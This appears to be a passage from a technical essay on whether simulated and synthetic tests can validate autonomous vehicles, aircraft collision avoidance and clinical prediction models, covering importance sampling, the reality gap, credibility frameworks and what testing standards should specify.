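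Searching at random is slow when failures are rare, so most methods score each run by how close it came to failure. For a collision, the score could be the smallest distance between the two vehicles. The search can then move towards scenarios with smaller distances before it has found a crash.

*Bayesian optimisation* is useful when each run is expensive. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, describe how it works for a logical scenario with parameters such as the speeds of two cars:

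1. The tester runs a few scenarios spread over the parameter ranges, usually two to five for each parameter.
2. A statistical model called a Gaussian process fits the scores, and predicts the score of every untested scenario together with the uncertainty of the prediction.
3. A selection rule picks the next scenario, favouring those that look dangerous or about which the model is very uncertain.
4. The simulator runs that scenario, the tester adds the result to the data, and the process repeats from step 2.

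Suppose the closest approach so far is 1.5 metres. For one untested scenario the model predicts 2 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1, and for another it predicts 4 metres with a standard deviation of 3. The second scenario has about a 20% chance of producing an approach closer than 1.5 metres, while the first has almost none, despite its smaller predicted distance. A rule that maximises this chance would therefore choose the second.

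Awasthi and colleagues tested the method on software that plans a car's path on a straight two-lane highway, where the car has to follow or overtake slower traffic. The method found the groups of failures, such as driving off the road, with 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than a systematic grid of scenarios. However, the researchers had already run the grid and knew where the failures were, so they could stop the search once it had found at least one example from each group. The search could also stop after a set number of runs. On a new system, a tester wouldn't know how many groups there were and so couldn't tell from the search results whether any had been missed.

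*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the failures that are most likely to happen. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. The actions are the disturbances at each step of the simulation, and the reward is higher for failures that need more likely disturbances. For example, one crash might need a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 1,000, while another might need four in a row with a probability of 1 in 100 each, or 1 in 100 million overall. The method should favour the first. If the reward didn't depend on probability, the search might return a very unlikely failure, such as one where a pedestrian sprints across the road, turns round and jumps in front of the car.

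In formal terms, the search tries to find

$$\arg\max_{x}\; p(x) \quad \text{subject to the system failing under } x,$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of a whole sequence of disturbances. In practice, as Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* explains, it can be easier to minimise the safety score minus a multiple of $p(x)$, so that the search gets some credit for likely disturbances even before it finds a crash.

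*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) warns that search methods tend to converge on one type of failure rather than exploring every type. An engineer looking for faults to fix may not mind, since they can repair one and search again. But this can be a problem for estimating total risk, because even the most likely failure may account for only a small part of it if there are thousands of slightly less likely ones.

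### Estimating how often failures happen

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the natural probability of a scenario and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, each failure counts with weight $p(x)/q(x)$:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

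Take a made-up case in which another car makes a hard cut-in on 1 in 10,000 trips. The tester includes one in half of the runs, so each run with a cut-in has a weight of

$$\frac{1/10{,}000}{1/2} = \frac{1}{5{,}000}.$$

If 50 of 1,000 runs end in a crash, all of them after a cut-in, the estimated crash rate is

$$\frac{50}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{5{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

per trip. With natural traffic, the tester would have needed about 5 million runs to see 50 crashes.

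The standard error of this estimate is about 14%, but it doesn't account for error in the assumed frequency of hard cut-ins. If they really happen on 3 in 10,000 trips, the weight should have been three times as large, and the true crash rate is 3 in 100,000. Nothing in the 1,000 runs would reveal the mistake, because the tester supplied the frequency used in the calculation. Running a million simulations would shrink the standard error to under half a percent and leave the estimate just as wrong. Similarly, in 3S Testing, the spread between the generators can't show an error that they all share.

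The 500 or so runs without a cut-in reveal another weakness. None ended in a crash, so by the $3/n$ rule the crash rate in ordinary driving could still be as high as 0.6%. If it were 1 in 10,000, those runs would have a 95% chance of including no crash, and the total crash rate would be 11 times the estimate. The method works well only if the tester has a good idea of where the failures are. In theory, the estimate is right on average as long as $q(x)$ is above zero wherever a failure is possible, but this is not much protection when the number of runs is limited.

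### A real car in virtual traffic

Danger over a whole drive comes from combinations of many small decisions by many drivers, so a tester can't just double the number of cut-ins. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues built a simulation of ordinary traffic from records of real driving, then trained a neural network to make that traffic more dangerous. In the accelerated version, the other cars usually drive as they do in ordinary traffic, but at critical moments the network sets the probability that one selected car will make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The weight of a drive is the product of the ratios $p/q$ over all its steps, where $p$ is the probability of the cars' actions at that step in ordinary traffic and $q$ is their probability in the accelerated version.

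Training such a network is difficult because most moments in traffic contain no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded the uncritical moments and joined the critical ones together. In an experiment where a network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause more crashes from the remaining data, but failed to learn when the same method used all the data.

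They then compared the accelerated traffic with ordinary traffic in simulation. These are the numbers of test drives that each needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Accelerated traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

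To check the estimates, Feng and colleagues ran about 234 million drives in ordinary traffic and 3.15 million in accelerated traffic on the 400-metre highway. The raw rates were 1.58 crashes per 10 million drives in ordinary traffic and 3.21 per 1,000 in accelerated traffic. After weighting, the rates agreed within the precision of the tests, as did the rates for each type of crash and the distribution of crash speeds. Even with 234 million drives, the ordinary traffic must have produced only about 37 crashes, so the check could easily have missed an error of 20%, and a larger one for any single type of crash.

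Producing many simulated crashes doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. In one variant, where the network learned from tests it had generated itself, the simulated crash rate rose a lot during training, but the weighted estimate came out too low. In the method that worked, the training tests came from a policy that stayed fixed as the network learned.

The last experiments used a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks in Michigan. The car drove on empty roads while a simulator fed virtual traffic into its software. The estimates reached the same precision of 30% after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Feng and colleagues estimated that ordinary traffic would require 25 million and 21 million tests, more than 100,000 times as many. No real car could complete that many tests, so the track results couldn't be checked directly,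 as the simulated highway results were.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates "unbiased", meaning that they have the same expected value as estimates from their simulation of ordinary traffic. They treat that simulation as representative of the real world because it is based on real driving data. If real drivers cut in three times as often as simulated ones, the accelerated test will reproduce the simulation's error in much less time. The accelerated test varies only the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles. Feng and colleagues suggest adding conditions such as weather, which would require large amounts of data on how often each one occurs.

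Awasthi and colleagues object that methods which train traffic to be dangerous must retrain it whenever the driving software changes. Feng and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their network also gave accurate estimates for a second driving model without retraining, about 1,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. This is encouraging, but a developer who changes the software every few weeks would want evidence from more than two models.

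Other researchers have since worked on the estimates. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), the sampling probabilities depend on the current state of the simulation. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee for a limited number of runs, which gives a margin of error and the confidence that the estimate falls within it. The guarantee would help with the problem of unseen failures in ordinary driving, but it wouldn't correct a wrong assumption about how often cut-ins happen.

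### Aircraft encounters

Aviation has used simulation to measure rare failures for decades. An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and instructs the pilot to climb or descend if one comes too close. Mid-air collisions are too rare to count, so analysts count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. They draw simulated encounters from a statistical model of how aircraft meet, including their speeds, headings and climb rates and how these change. They simulate each encounter with and without the system, and calculate the *risk ratio*:

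$$R = \frac{P(\text{near collision with the system})}{P(\text{near collision without it})}.$$

If $R$ is 0.1, the system reduces near collisions by 90%. Analysts also look at the near collisions that happen only when the system is in use, because the overall ratio can be low even if some instructions made things worse.

The ratio avoids one of the problems with estimating a crash rate. If the analysts have underestimated the total number of encounters by a factor of three, the error cancels, because it affects both probabilities equally. An error in the mix of encounters doesn't cancel. Suppose that 1% of encounters would lead to a near collision without the system. The system reduces this to 0.05% when the other aircraft flies steadily, but only to 0.5% when it changes course late. If 10% of encounters involve a late change, then

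$$R = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.5}{1} = 0.095.$$

If the true share is 30%, the ratio is 0.185, and almost twice as many near collisions remain as the analysts expected. To run the simulation, the analysts also have to assume how quickly pilots will follow the instructions.

Machine learning had a limited role in these systems. TCAS II, which airliners have carried since the 1990s, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers specified a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and assigned penalties to near collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then calculated the instruction with the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stored the results in a large table. The instructions therefore came from optimisation against a model rather than learning from examples, although researchers later trained neural networks to approximate such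 a table.

The simulator, however, did have learned parts. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory fitted the probabilities in their encounter models for US airspace to radar recordings of real flights. The developers of ACAS X optimised it on a much simpler model of aircraft motion than the ones they used to test it. This mattered because a system that is optimised and tested on the same model will score well even where that model is wrong.

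Researchers have also applied the newer methods to aviation, including adaptive stress testing to find likely failures and importance sampling to estimate their distribution. The aviation results are good evidence that testers can measure rare failures with a statistical simulator, but the task was easier than it is for cars. A few dozen numbers can describe an encounter between two aircraft, and radar records most of them. A busy junction has many road users who all react to each other, and a car's software has to recognise them in camera images before it can avoid them.

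## When a simulated result can be believed

A driving simulator has to approximate much more than an aircraft encounter model does, and any of its approximations could change the result of a test. Engineers call the difference between what happens in a simulated test and what happens in the same test in the real world the *reality gap*. The third premise of the argument for synthetic testing is that testers can find out how much this gap matters.

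A poor simulator can lead to two kinds of error. *False confidence* occurs when a system passes in simulation but would fail in reality, so a dangerous car may reach the road. A *false alarm* occurs when a system fails only in simulation, and engineers waste time looking for a fault that doesn't exist. A high rate of agreement with reality can hide false confidence, the more serious error. If a car would fail in 10 of 1,000 scenarios, a simulator that never reports a failure agrees with reality 99% of the time but misses all 10 failures.

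### Why realistic pictures aren't enough

*Realism* is resemblance to real scenes and behaviour. *Fidelity* is how accurately a model reproduces selected properties of the real thing, such as a car's braking distance. A simulator that draws cars as grey boxes can have high fidelity for braking and hardly any realism. A tester could use it to check whether a car leaves enough room to stop, but not whether its camera recognises a pedestrian.

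A simulation's *validity* depends on its intended use. Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* that no model is absolutely valid, only "sufficiently valid" for the use it was validated for. They call the conditions under which a model is sufficiently valid its *validity domain*. If engineers have checked a tyre model only on dry roads, its validity domain doesn't include ice.

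*Credibility* is justified confidence in a simulation's results for one stated purpose. Some definitions omit the justification. Braun and colleagues quote one that describes credibility as the quality to elicit belief or trust, which an impressive animation could have without deserving that trust.

Realistic images can be misleading because a neural network may respond to details that people don't notice, and so react differently to real and synthetic images that look alike to a person. Conversely, an obvious visual flaw may not affect how the car drives. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a causal chain in which a discrepancy matters to a test only if it changes the system's behaviour and that change alters the verdict.

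If a simulated car travelling at 10 metres per second starts braking 0.1 seconds earlier than the real car would, it stops 1 metre shorter. If the simulated car stops 3 metres before a pedestrian, the real one will stop 2 metres before, and both pass. If the simulated car stops half a metre before the pedestrian, the real one will hit them. The same error changes the test result only in the second scenario, so a tester can't judge a simulator by the size of its errors alone.

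### How often simulated failures recur

The most direct way to check a simulated result is to run the same test in reality. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) does this with a small car that had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles on an indoor track. One version of the driving software was a single neural network that turned camera images into steering commands. The other used a depth sensor and had separate parts for detecting obstacles, planning a path and following it.

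They also tried two mixtures of simulation and reality. In one, the real car drove on the real track but its software received only simulated sensor data. In the other, the software received the real sensor data with virtual objects added. On an easy layout, every run succeeded in every set-up. These are the failures in the three cases where simulation and reality disagreed:

| Software and track | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual objects added | Reality |
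|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder layout | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular software, harder layout | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The same simulator therefore produced both false alarms and false confidence. The false alarms may have arisen partly because the network was trained only on real images, so the simulated ones differed from its training data. In the new room, the real surroundings differed from that data, and the researchers suspect that the simulator did not reveal this because its visuals stayed the same.

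To find the source of the modular software's failures, the researchers gave it the exact positions of the obstacles, so it no longer had to detect them. It then completed all eight runs in both simulation and reality. This suggests that the simulator had made detection too easy. However, the samples are small, and a split as uneven as four failures in eight runs against none in eight would occur about 8% of the time even if detection made no difference.

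The simulated car's movements were also inaccurate. With a fixed throttle it travelled 30% too far, and its left turns had a radius 45% too small. But these errors didn't change the test verdicts once the software had the obstacles' correct positions, perhaps because it kept correcting its course as it drove. A tester who looked only at the movement errors might have improved the wrong part of the simulator.

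In an earlier experiment with more test cases, *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) drove a 1:16 scale car around a real track and a simulated copy of it, while distorting the camera images with effects such as noise, blur and fog. In 285 pairs of tests, the outcome was equally severe in 58%, worse on the real track in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. Of 86 tests that the car passed in simulation, it failed 25 on the real track.

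The pattern reversed with *adversarial* distortions, which an attacker designs to make the network steer the wrong way. In 36 pairs, the outcome was worse in simulation 16 times and never worse in reality. So the direction of the simulator's errors depended on the type of test, and a single accuracy figure would have been misleading. Some of the disagreement may also come from the driving software, because the simulated and physical cars used separately trained networks.

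Stocco and colleagues still found the simulator useful for choosing which tests to repeat on a real track. During each simulated test, they measured the network's uncertainty by switching off random parts of it and seeing how much its steering changed. From the 86 tests that the car passed in simulation, they picked 42 with high uncertainty to repeat. These included 21 of the 25 that the car failed on the real track, whereas a random choice of 42 would include about 12.

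Results from small cars on indoor tracks may not carry over to full-size cars on streets. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a full-size Lincoln and a pedestrian dummy at a test site in California. They first simulated 1,294 versions of a scene where the car turns right while a pedestrian hesitates in the road, and the car came too close in 2% of them. They then repeated seven versions on the track. The two that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs, including one collision, and the five that were safe in simulation were safe in 14 of 15.

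A simulator with a 14 in 15 success rate on the cases it passes can still miss most of the real failures if it passes nearly every case, as it did here. Suppose the rates on the track held for all 1,294 versions. The simulator flagged about 26 of them as unsafe, of which 16 would be unsafe in reality. It passed about 1,268, and if 1 in 15 of these were unsafe, it would have missed 85. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Fremont and colleagues picked three of the five safe cases they tested for being close to simulated failures, and the one unsafe run came from this group.

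Real tests vary as well. In five track runs of one safe version, the closest distance between the car and the pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, so a single real run is a poor standard for judging a simulator. More runs would help, but eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs.

### Comparing simulators with each other

Comparing one simulator with another is much cheaper. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested the same pedestrian warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a simple scene with a straight road, one car and one pedestrian, and removed buildings and shadows from the PreScan version. A search program produced 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator, and the researchers then ran these in the other.

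The warning system failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios, but only 78 of these (34%) were also failures in Pro-SiVIC. Of the 236 failures found in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) recurred in PreScan. In many of the scenarios where the failure did not recur, the car and the pedestrian never came close to each other in the second simulator, so the difference came from how they moved and not from the warning system. The only conclusion both simulators supported was that the system tended to fail when the car was travelling at 72 km/h or more.

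Borg and colleagues recommend testing in several simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) supports this with an experiment on lane-keeping software, in which two simulators combined predicted failures better than either alone. However, the predicted failures occurred in a *digital twin*, a detailed virtual copy of a particular car, rather than in the physical car.

Agreement between simulators is weak evidence that a result is correct if the simulators share mistakes. If neither models glare from a low sun, both may show the car detecting a pedestrian it would miss in real glare.

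Testers can partly check a simulated failure against recorded data. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that takes a failure scenario found in simulation and looks for matching scenes in a collection of real recordings. The tester can then run the software on those recordings to see whether it still fails. This can expose false alarms caused by unrealistic sensor data, but it only works if someone has recorded the scenario, and it has the usual limits of a replay test.

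### What the research has measured

In October 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues published a survey of 235 studies that measure or reduce the reality gap in tests of automated driving, chosen from 4,195 publications. Of these studies, 76% try to reduce the gap and 94% report some form of validation or measurement.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because it includes very different kinds of evidence. One study might compare the sharpness of real and simulated images, while another compares crashes. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measurements into four families: sensors and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Only 61 of the 235 studies used more than one family, and only three used all four. A study that measures only image similarity can't show whether better images changed any verdict. A study that uses several families may not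 show this either, since it can report image quality and crash rates without showing that one affects the other.

The survey doesn't establish how many studies traced a discrepancy between simulation and reality through to its effect on a test's verdict. Others would struggle to find out, because 80% of the studies report no public code, data or other materials. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for new benchmarks that report how often simulation and reality agree on a pass or a fail, with false confidence and false alarms counted separately. Until more of these exist, a developer can't look up a reliable general error rate for simulated tests and has to justify relying on each simulator for each use.

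### How engineers assess credibility

Several frameworks set out what such a case should contain. ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers on simulating medical devices, starts with the decision the simulation will inform. The user rates how strongly the decision depends on the simulation and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The higher these are, the more evidence the simulation needs. For example, a developer who uses a simulator to choose which scenarios to try first on a test track can tolerate many errors, but needs much stronger evidence if the simulator will replace the track tests.

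The evidence is usually of three types:

- *Verification* checks that the program does its calculations correctly. For example, an engineer might halve the simulation's time step and confirm that the stopping distance hardly changes.
- *Validation* compares the results with real measurements. A program can pass verification and fail validation if it correctly solves equations that contain the wrong value for tyre grip.
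- *Uncertainty quantification* works out how far the results could shift because of things that nobody knows exactly, such as how worn the tyres are.

The same distinctions apply to synthetic patients. Segal and colleagues verified their simulated hospitals by confirming that the outcome rates matched those they had specified. Validation would mean comparing the model's performance on those synthetic patients with its performance on real patients.

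*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other frameworks. The Predictive Capability Maturity Model rates a simulation separately on six aspects, including its geometry, physics, validation and treatment of uncertainty. Separate ratings can show, for instance, that a model has an excellent 3D shape but nobody has compared its results with measurements. NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009B, also covers where the data came from, technical review and management. Its requirements apply throughout a model's life, so engineers must go through them again after every change. Barbedienne and colleagues consider the standard most suitable for simulations where errors would have severe consequences.

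They object mainly that these assessments rest largely on what developers report about their own models. A carmaker may buy a sensor model from a supplier as compiled software, which protects the supplier's know-how but prevents the carmaker from inspecting the model. The supplier may also be unable to share its test data. Its answers to a questionnaire then reflect what it believes or is willing to state about the model, and the carmaker has little means of checking them.

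The frameworks still have some value because they require a supplier to state what it validated and under which conditions, and others can test those claims later. But a high rating isn't independent evidence of accuracy, and two models with the same rating could differ a lot in how well they predict real failures.

### Credible parts and the whole

Even honest and accurate reports about each part don't settle whether the whole simulation is credible, because small errors in the parts can add up. Suppose a simulated car travels at 20 metres per second towards a pedestrian 37.5 metres away. It starts to brake after 0.5 seconds and slows at 8 metres per second squared, so it stops after

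$$20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 35 \text{ metres.}$$

Suppose the real sensor takes 0.1 seconds longer to detect the pedestrian, and the real brakes are 5% weaker. With only the slower sensor, the car would stop after 37 metres, and with only the weaker brakes after 36.3. Either way it would miss the pedestrian. With both, it needs

$$20 \times 0.6 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 7.6} \approx 38.3 \text{ metres,}$$

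and hits them. The teams responsible for the sensor model and the brake model could each show that their own error doesn't change the verdict, and the simulated test would still be wrong.

Errors can also cancel out. If the sensor model were too slow and the brake model too strong, the simulated stopping distance might be about right at 20 metres per second. It would then be wrong at other speeds, because the delay adds a distance proportional to the speed, while the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Successfully validating the whole simulation at one speed therefore doesn't show that its parts are accurate.

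Connecting the models can also create problems, such as data arriving late. In *A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing* (2021), Schütt, Steimle and colleagues wrote that they knew of no established method for validating coupled simulation models and the mechanisms that connect them.

Barbedienne and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly each part affects the output that matters for the decision. In the braking example, the sensor error adds 2 metres and the brake error about 1.3, so the tester might check the sensor model first. The simplest form of this *sensitivity analysis* changes one input at a time by a small amount. A simulation with 50 inputs needs only 51 runs, but the results may not hold far from the chosen settings. Other methods explore the whole range of each input but need more runs. Barbedienne and colleagues point out that all these methods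 rate individual parameters, so they don't directly show how much a whole component contributes.

Braun and colleagues propose attaching a *contract* to every model that states the assumed operating conditions and the accuracy guaranteed under them. A brake model's contract might guarantee stopping distances within 3% on dry roads. Each test case also has a contract, which states its conditions and the accuracy it requires. A program can then check whether the models' combined guarantees are good enough for the test. It would reject the dry-road brake model for a test in the rain.

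This could prevent a common misuse of simulation, applying a model outside the conditions in which it has been checked. It would also deal with the braking example if the test's contract required more accuracy than the combined models could guarantee. But somebody still has to establish each guarantee, and if the supplier does so, the problem of self-reporting remains.

### Correcting a simulated score with real tests

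Testers can avoid some of these difficulties by treating the whole simulation as a black box and measuring its error directly. In a made-up example, a system gets 95% of 10,000 simulated cases right. The tester also runs 200 cases both ways. In these, the system is right 95% of the time in simulation and 91% of the time in reality. The simulator is 4 points too optimistic, so the tester subtracts 4 points from the large simulated score:

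$$\hat\theta = \bar S_{10{,}000} + (\bar R_{200} - \bar S_{200}) = 0.95 + (0.91 - 0.95) = 0.91.$$

Here $\bar S$ is the average score in simulation and $\bar R$ the average in reality. Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*, because it uses many easily obtained predictions to add precision to a few real measurements. It requires the 200 cases to be a random sample of the same kinds of cases as the 10,000.

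The estimate is the same as the score from the 200 real cases alone, but it is more precise. Suppose simulation and reality disagree in 10 of the 200 cases. For the averages to differ by 4 points, the simulator must have been too optimistic in nine of these and too pessimistic in one. The difference between the two scores is then zero in 95% of cases, and its variance is $0.05 - 0.04^2$. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

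$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.05 - 0.04^2}{200}} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 points. The 200 real cases alone give

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.91 \times 0.09}{200}} \approx 0.020,$$

or 2.0 points. To reach the same precision without simulation, the tester would need about 330 real cases, so the simulator has saved about 130 real tests.

Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 paired cases. With a million simulated cases instead of 10,000, the corrected score would still have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The uncorrected score of 95% has a standard error of 0.2 points, but it is 4 points too high.

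The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. Suppose it had the same average scores but its errors were unrelated to the real ones. It would then disagree with reality in about 26 of the 200 cases, and the standard error would rise to 2.6 points, which is worse than ignoring the simulation. Testers can guard against this by giving the simulation a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta = \bar R_{200} + \lambda\,(\bar S_{10{,}000} - \bar S_{200}).$$

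A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the real cases. The paired results show which weight gives the smallest standard error.

This weighted form is an example of *control variates*, an older technique that *Sim2Val* (2025) applies to automated driving. Its simulator reconstructs recorded drives, which makes it easy to pair real and simulated results. For one measurement, the closest distance during events at intersections, 138 paired cases gave the same precision as 807 real cases alone. The correlation between the real and simulated results was 0.995, compared with about 0.65 in the made-up example. The correlation might be much lower for a simulator that invents scenes.

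A correction of this kind also goes out of date when the developer retrains the driving software or replaces a sensor model, because the 200 pairs come from the old combination and the error may have changed. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest identifying which claims an update affects and repeating only the comparisons those claims need.

Paired tests help much less with rare failures. If simulation and reality agree in all 200 cases, they could still disagree in up to 1.5% of cases overall, by the $3/n$ rule. If the simulator estimates a crash rate of 1 in 100,000 trips, the paired tests can't rule out a true rate about 1,500 times as high. Checking such an estimate directly would take roughly as many real trips as the simulation was meant to replace.

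The correction also applies only to conditions that the real cases cover. At the first hospital, a random sample of 200 patients would include about two people over 85, so the corrected score could be accurate overall and still be badly wrong for the oldest patients. To correct a synthetic test of older patients at the second hospital, the tester needs real outcomes for older patients there. The tester needs fewer of these outcomes if the synthetic results track the real ones closely.

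## What a testing standard must specify

The hospital's statisticians could run these checks for a single model, but a standard has to set them out in advance, for models and hospitals its writers know nothing about. The argument's fourth premise is that a standard can do this without making the tests worthless. Van Breugel and van der Schaar's two industrial examples, the data sheet and the crash test, suggest quite different ways to do it.

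### Data sheets and crash tests

The maker of a voltage regulator might measure its output from −40 to 125 °C and publish the curve. A freezer designer and an engine controller designer will look at different parts of it. In a crash test, the testing body chooses the conditions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, introduced its small overlap test in 2012. In this test, a car hits a barrier at 64 km/h with a quarter of its width, on the driver's side, and gets one of four ratings from good to poor.

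Buyers can easily compare such ratings, and carmakers responded to them. According to the IIHS's *Small overlap gap*, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. The main changes were stronger passenger compartments, fenders that absorb energy, and parts that make the car slide sideways on impact (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014, *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*).

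The test probably saved lives too. *IIHS Small Overlap Front Crash Test Makes Impact* reports that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, after adjustment for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver demographics. The redesigned cars may have had other improvements, so the structural changes may not account for the whole difference.

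Cars didn't always protect people as well outside the tested conditions. When the IIHS ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one would have earned a good rating, Automotive Fleet reports. The IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017. By then, many of the cars had improved passenger airbags that "appear to be designed to do well in our test", according to an IIHS engineer quoted in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). Developers of machine learning models would presumably also improve whatever a standard measured, so the choice of what to measure matters a lot.

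Both approaches are harder to apply to a learned model. A regulator's output depends on a few physical quantities and usually changes smoothly between measured points, while the hospital model's output depends on dozens of patient characteristics and on matters outside the model, such as how staff code diagnoses. A crash rating stays valid while the manufacturer keeps building the same car, but a developer may update a model every few months. A fixed set of synthetic patients would also suit some hospitals much better than others. A useful standard would therefore mostly specify how to build and report a test for a declared use, and let the test cases vary.

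### Conditions and shifts

The developer must first declare the operating conditions. For the hospital model, these might include the patients' ages, how they were admitted, the coding system and the cases in which doctors shouldn't use the model. If the developer declares only "adult inpatients", they could present a test on 50-year-olds as evidence about 90-year-olds.

The standard then needs a rule for which shifts to test and how large to make them. In 3S Testing, where a tester can shift ages by adding $s$ years, van Breugel and colleagues shift a yes-or-no column by lowering its log odds by $s$:

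$$\operatorname{logit} p^s = \operatorname{logit} p^0 - s,$$

where $p^0$ is the original share of patients with a "yes" and $p^s$ the new one. The same $s$ can mean very different things. With $s = 1$, a share of 50% falls to 27% and a share of 5% falls to 1.9%, while the average age rises by a single year.

It seems better to base the size of numerical shifts on the conditions the developer has declared than on standard deviations. If the developer declares the model fit for populations with an average age of 50 to 80, the test should cover that whole range. Standard deviations would put shifts on a common scale, but a hospital whose patients are all of similar age would then get an easier test than one with a wide mix. Testers should also have to state what they assumed would stay the same, since a reader can't see this from the results.

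### Coverage

*Coverage* is the share of the declared operating conditions that a set of tests exercises. Suppose five factors matter for the hospital model: age, admission route, kidney function, chronic illness and the completeness of the record. If each has four levels, there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations.

*Pairwise testing* needs far fewer tests. Any two factors have $4 \times 4 = 16$ combinations of levels, and 16 tests can cover each combination exactly once for every pair of factors. These tests find any failure that depends on only one or two factors, provided that a test detects the failure whenever the levels that cause it are present.

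Pairwise testing can miss failures that depend on three or more factors. For example, a tester might vary three yes-or-no factors: whether the patient is over 85, arrived as an emergency and has poor kidney function. Four types of patient cover every combination of answers for any two factors: one with none of the three characteristics, and one for each way of having exactly two. None of these patients has all three, so the tests would miss a failure that occurs only in patients who do.

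In the larger example, any three factors have 64 combinations of levels, and the 16 tests include only 16 of them, so they would miss three-quarters of the possible three-factor failures. A suitable set of 64 tests covers every combination of three factors, and covering every combination of four takes 256.

For a statistical model, each of these tests uses a whole group of patients. With 400 synthetic patients per group, 64 tests need 25,600 patients. A generator can easily produce that many, but it may not produce them accurately, since the first hospital may never have seen some of the combinations. As in a search for failures, the proportion of tests that fail isn't a failure rate.

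Coverage can also refer to the model's own behaviour. Saha and colleagues train a decision tree to imitate the model and spread the test cases evenly over its branches, so that the tests reach different regions of the model's decision-making. This works without access to the model's internals. But if the model wrongly ignores kidney function, an accurate imitation will have no branch for it, and the tests may miss the error. A standard should require coverage of the declared conditions, with coverage of the model's decisions as an addition.

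### Metrics, pass marks and uncertainty

If a fifth of patients die within a year, a program that predicts survival for everyone is right 80% of the time, as often as the hospital's model. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* about an app advertised as detecting melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that never reported it could score about as well. They argue that choosing and balancing metrics, selecting test data and setting thresholds all involve judgements about which errors are acceptable.

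To see why, count a missed death as equal to $U$ false alarms. Model A misses 10 deaths and raises 100 false alarms, while model B misses 30 deaths and raises 40 false alarms. Model A does less harm if

$$10U + 100 < 30U + 40,$$

which means that $U$ is greater than 3. No amount of test data can determine $U$, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that some people reject weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health system at all. A standard could avoid settling the question by requiring developers to report both kinds of error separately, so that each hospital can apply its own weights.

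A pass mark needs a rule for uncertain results. Suppose the pass mark is an accuracy of 80% and the standard error is 2 percentage points. If the estimate only has to reach 80%, a model with a true accuracy of 78% will pass about 16% of the time. If the estimate has to be two standard errors above the mark, that chance drops to about 0.1%, but a model with a true accuracy of 84% will fail half the time. The stricter rule therefore shifts risk from patients to developers.

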